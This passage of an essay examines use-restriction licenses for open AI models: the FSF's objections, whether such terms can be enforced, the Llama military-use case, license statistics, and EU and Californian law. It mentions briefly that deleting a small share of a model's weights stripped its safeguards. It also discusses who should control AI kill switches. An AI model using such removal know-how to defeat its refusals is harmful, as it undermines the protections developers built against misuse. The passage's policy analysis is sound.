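The Free Software Foundation's *Anchoring the FSF in its values* (2025), a board statement, calls for democratic laws in place of license restrictions. It warns that each restriction would split the free software community, and it objects to letting companies decide which uses of computing to prohibit. Meta answers to its shareholders and publishes its own interpretation of its policy, whereas a legislature answers to voters and independent courts interpret its laws.

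A license is less coercive than a law, though, because people can decline it, and the developer didn't have to release the model at all. McDuff and colleagues say developers who can't write their own legal terms often have to choose between releasing their work without restrictions and not releasing it. If a developer would otherwise keep the model private, a restrictive license leaves users better off. But some developers would otherwise use a license like MIT or Apache 2.0, and their restrictions leave users worse off.

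Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that people who refuse the terms must go without the model, and that licenses may entrench existing power. They suggest letting the communities whose data went into a system vote on its license. This would make developers more accountable, but the people a system harms may not be the ones who supplied its data.

One argument for use restrictions is that licenses fill a gap until the law catches up. McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are best equipped to handle a technology in the long term, which suggests that license restrictions should lapse once a legislature has acted, but the restrictions remain in force. Two of the seven licenses in their study forbid real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, and the clause lists no exceptions. The European Union has since passed its AI Act, which also restricts this practice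 but lets police use it in some cases that the licenses still forbid, such as a search for a kidnapped child.

For contested but lawful uses like this one, the legislature has a better claim to decide than the developer. The developer's claim is strongest where the government is the abuser, as in Garrett's examples, because the victims can't expect that government's laws to protect them. The FSF could reply with Stallman's prediction that the state will ignore the license. That is a better reply than objecting that developers shouldn't have such power, since it is hard to see why a torturer's freedom to run a program deserves protection.

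### Can a nonfree system be justified?

At FOSDEM in 2025, the FSF's staff treated whether software is free and whether it does good as separate questions, so they ruled out even an environmental limit they might favor.

Another audience member asked about a system for detecting images of child sexual abuse, whose developers would need such images to train it but shouldn't publish them. The Free Software Foundation speaker replied that there may be moments when "a non-free system is morally justifiable," but added that the staff were still asking themselves this question. She also defended a strict standard, arguing that an easy way out would discourage people from looking for solutions that protect both privacy and freedom.

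This exchange was about withheld training data, not use restrictions. The FSF has made no similar allowance for licenses that forbid certain uses, and in its April 2026 post it calls RAIL licenses unethical as well as nonfree.

A supporter of ethical source could call this inconsistent, because if protecting abused children may justify withholding data, protecting people from surveillance might justify withholding permission to run a program. The FSF could reply that publishing the images would itself harm the children, whereas permission to run a program harms nobody until someone misuses the program. The strength of this reply depends on how much responsibility developers bear for foreseeable misuse of their work.

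## Do use restrictions make open models safer?

The question of how much responsibility a developer bears for misuse is less pressing if a license clause wouldn't prevent it. A clause can prevent misuse by deterring people who respect it or fear a lawsuit, or by giving the developer a way to stop someone in court. A lawsuit requires a legal right that the user has violated, evidence of the violation, and someone entitled to sue. All three are in doubt when anyone can download the weights.

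### Can anyone own a model's weights?

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in their models' weights. Copyright protects expression but not procedures. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so a court could well find them purely functional. If the weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy or run them, and a user who ignores the license does not infringe copyright.

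The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But some American courts won't enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright law leaves unprotected, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose a student accepts a model's license, downloads the weights and posts them on a file-sharing site with no license attached. A scammer who downloads them there never agreed to the license, so it doesn't bind him. The student has broken the flow-down clause and might be liable, but suing the student doesn't stop the scammer.

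This argument also applies to copyleft. Without copyright, Henderson and Lemley write, a copyleft license "becomes relatively meaningless." A GPL-style requirement to share modified weights would then be about as hard to enforce as a license's ban on medical advice. Permissive licenses such as MIT would lose very little, because they impose so few conditions.

### Vague clauses

The lawyer Kate Downing raised a different doubt in a 2023 post on the RAIL licenses, writing that their vagueness "would likely make some of these restrictions unenforceable." Mitchell replies in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?* that contract law has no rule making vague terms unenforceable. Courts strike down vague criminal laws, but those laws apply to people whether or not they agree to them. A court can declare a whole contract void if it is so indefinite that the two sides never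 made a deal, but this is rare and would leave the user with no license. Otherwise, judges interpret unclear terms using dictionaries and evidence of context, and as a last resort they may choose the reading less favorable to the side that drafted the term.

Mitchell seems right that a ban on harassment isn't void merely because people disagree about borderline cases. But his reply doesn't help a developer who has neither a copyright nor a contract with the user.

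He also thinks that vague terms can deter people more widely than precise ones, because a company that can't tell exactly what is prohibited will avoid anything close to it. The creator of the JSON license says IBM repeatedly asked him to waive the requirement to use his software for good and not evil. His account is evidence that large companies take even very vague clauses seriously, but not that such clauses improve safety, since IBM presumably had no harmful use in mind.

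### Who would sue?

Mitchell points out that the flow-down clause in BigScience OpenRAIL-M doesn't specify who may enforce the restrictions. Suppose a company improves a BigScience model and one of its customers uses the new version to harass a neighbor. The license doesn't make clear whether the neighbor or BigScience can sue the customer, or whether the company must. The GPL raises similar questions. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for source code, arguing that it could enforce the license because it had bought Vizio televisions.

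Mitchell suggests that a stronger license could require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations, and could let people affected by abuse sue, as the Hippocratic License does.

As of late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. Some had suspended accounts, but that works only when the model runs on the company's own servers. Yet many people have used open image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which almost all of these models' licenses prohibit. Cost doesn't fully explain the lack of lawsuits, since some of these developers are among the largest companies in the world.

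The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that misused open models to make such images, but the suit relied on California's law against unfair business practices, not on a license. No developer appears to have brought a case based on a use restriction since then.

### Finding out about violations

Developers can't act on violations they don't know about, and people who run a model on their own computers don't have to tell anyone what they are doing. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) call for better ways to detect violations. They examined the licenses of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, as well as licenses that people had made with the team's online license generator. The most popular clauses in the generated licenses dealt with deception, lawbreaking and malware. The least popular dealt with activities that risk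 death or injury, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of imagining how a text-generating model would cause such harm.

These data show which restrictions developers place on users but not whether users follow them, so the paper offers no evidence that any clause has prevented harm. It describes tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking." Software that scans code can detect a particular model in a product, but it may not show what the product is for.

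The paper mentions several partial remedies. Members of the public could report suspected violations on a forum, as they already do for open source software. Developers could build a fingerprint into a model to recognize it inside someone else's product, or a watermark into its output to show which model produced a text or image. These methods identify the model more readily than the purpose it was used for. A watermark might show that a certain model wrote a leaflet about diabetes, and the leaflet's content would show that somebody had used the model for medical advice. But if a police force uses the model to rank suspects and keeps the output to itself, outsiders have no output to examine.

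A license could close some of this gap by requiring users to report what they do with the model, but that requirement itself breaches freedom zero.

### Llama and the Chinese military

The best-known violation of a use restriction broke Meta's ban on military use. On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body, had used an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. A paper the researchers wrote that June described the tool, which was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta responded that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorized and violated its acceptable use policy.

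Meta isn't known to have taken legal action, and any action would probably have failed. The weights were already in China, and a Chinese court was unlikely to order the army to delete them at an American company's request. The case supports Stallman's prediction that states would ignore such terms.

On November 4, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to American agencies working on defense and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It later extended this to several allied governments. Meta would have had little need to announce this if every state ignored use restrictions. Contractors with legal departments and assets that a court can reach had good reason to want permission.

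So the ban did bind some military users, but they were the ones willing to ask. Once Meta gave them permission, the general ban on military use became closer to a rule that Meta chooses which armed forces may use Llama. The force Meta objected to had used it anyway. This is a single case, and we can't tell from it how many other armies or arms makers the clause deterred.

### How many models carry use restrictions?

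McDuff and colleagues estimated that about 40,000 software and model repositories used responsible AI licenses by the end of 2023. Their later figures imply that roughly 78,000 models on Hugging Face alone used them by May 2025.

*License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, has more recent figures from a scan of about 2.9 million models in May 2026. Almost 70 percent had no license, and more than two thirds of the rest had one that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved for software. So at most about one model in ten had a license that the OSI hasn't approved, and not all of those licenses forbid particular uses. OpenRAIL was the most common license family after Apache and MIT.

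License labels aren't always right. RedMonk notes that some developers put an Apache license on models trained using Llama, though they can't grant rights they don't have. Some Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot and some models from the French company Mistral use a "Modified MIT License" whose changes make it no longer open source.

In these totals, a hobbyist's experiment also counts as much as a model that millions of people use. Gabriel Toscano, a researcher working with the Open Source Initiative, looked at major developers separately in October 2025. These developers generally released their largest models under their own restrictive licenses and used standard open source licenses for smaller or older ones. Google had 638 models under Apache 2.0 and 329 under its Gemma license, which forbids a list of uses. Alibaba had 236 of its 362 Qwen models under Apache 2.0, while one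 of its own licenses required firms with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission.

Several leading developers have nonetheless released strong models without use restrictions. DeepSeek's earlier license prohibited military use "in any way," but the company switched to the MIT license for R1. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Meta did the same for Muse Glimmer a year later. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, a news feed, lists recent IBM and Mistral models under Apache 2.0, though these are small and specialized. Stable Diffusion, by contrast, went from a license with use restrictions to an open source one and back.

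This variety weakens the safety case for any single restrictive license. A person whose plans would violate Llama's policy can download a model that has no such policy. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights. A restriction would matter more if one open model were far better than the rest, or if every developer of a strong model imposed the same restriction.

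### Licenses in European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act gives developers a reason to avoid most use restrictions. It requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. It waives this requirement for a model under a free and open source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The waiver doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

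In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on which licenses qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions. Licenses that allow only research or noncommercial use don't qualify, nor do those that cap the number of users. Llama's 700-million-user clause therefore disqualifies it, whatever its acceptable use policy forbids. A license can still qualify with reasonable restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

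The EU guidelines are more lenient than the FSF, which allows no exception for safety. For example, a license that bans only the use of a model in weapons might count as free and open source under the guidelines, while the FSF would call it nonfree. OpenRAIL-M is a harder case under the guidelines because its banned uses range from exploiting minors to interpreting medical test results, and a blanket ban on interpreting test results may not be a reasonable way to address the risk.

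California has gone further and made one license term compulsory. Its AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden markers in the content their systems produce. A provider that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to preserve the system's ability to add these markers, and must revoke the license within 96 hours of learning that someone has removed it. Henderson and Lemley think legislators rely too heavily on terms that no court has tested, and would rather have statutes forbid the bad uses directly. The FSF has another reason to object, because free software licenses let users remove any feature they like.

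### What can a safety-minded developer do?

The most reliable precaution is not to release the model. The FSF doesn't object to this, since in its view a developer who doesn't distribute a program wrongs no one. It does object when a company keeps a program private and has the public use it on the company's server, because the company then controls the users' computing. But that control also helps with safety. A company that runs the model on its own server can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Henderson and Lemley note, although it may have to read confidential material to do so. A developer who wants to share a model and meet the FSF's standards has to give up that control.

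Developers who do release weights can limit what the model is able to do by training it to refuse certain requests or leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Freedom zero allows both. Henderson and Lemley recommend relying more on technical measures and less on legal terms, but they acknowledge that the measures are fragile. In one experiment they cite, deleting just 3 percent of a model's weights removed its safeguards. Other researchers are working on models that are harder to alter, which would make misuse more difficult but not impossible.

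Such measures could conflict with the rest of the FSF's definition. A model built to resist retraining is harder for everyone to modify, including people with good reasons to do so. If the developer published the complete training inputs, as the FSF asks, anyone with enough computing power could train a version without the safeguards.

Even so, building a safeguard takes more effort than writing a clause, and some developers have written clauses without building safeguards to match. Henderson and Lemley report that models answered requests for medical, legal and financial advice even though their developers' terms prohibited it. A developer who believes such advice is dangerous could at least have trained the model to decline.

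The remaining option is to support laws against harmful uses, which the FSF recommends in place of license restrictions. But it doesn't welcome every law that aims at safety. On September 18, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a study of new AI safety rules, including whether to require an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch," in the most advanced models. *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (Hall, 2026) describes the response from Greg Farough, the FSF's campaigns manager. Farough objected to the "centralization of power over our computing" that would result if the companies that provide the models controlled the kill switches, though he didn't oppose the switches as such. He also didn't trust an independent organization to verify them.

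Hall takes him to mean that only the user should be able to activate the switch, though he didn't say so that plainly. Freedom zero supports this too, because anyone else who controlled the switch could stop the user from running the program. A switch under the user's control would help when a model behaves in ways the user doesn't want, but it wouldn't stop a user who intends harm.
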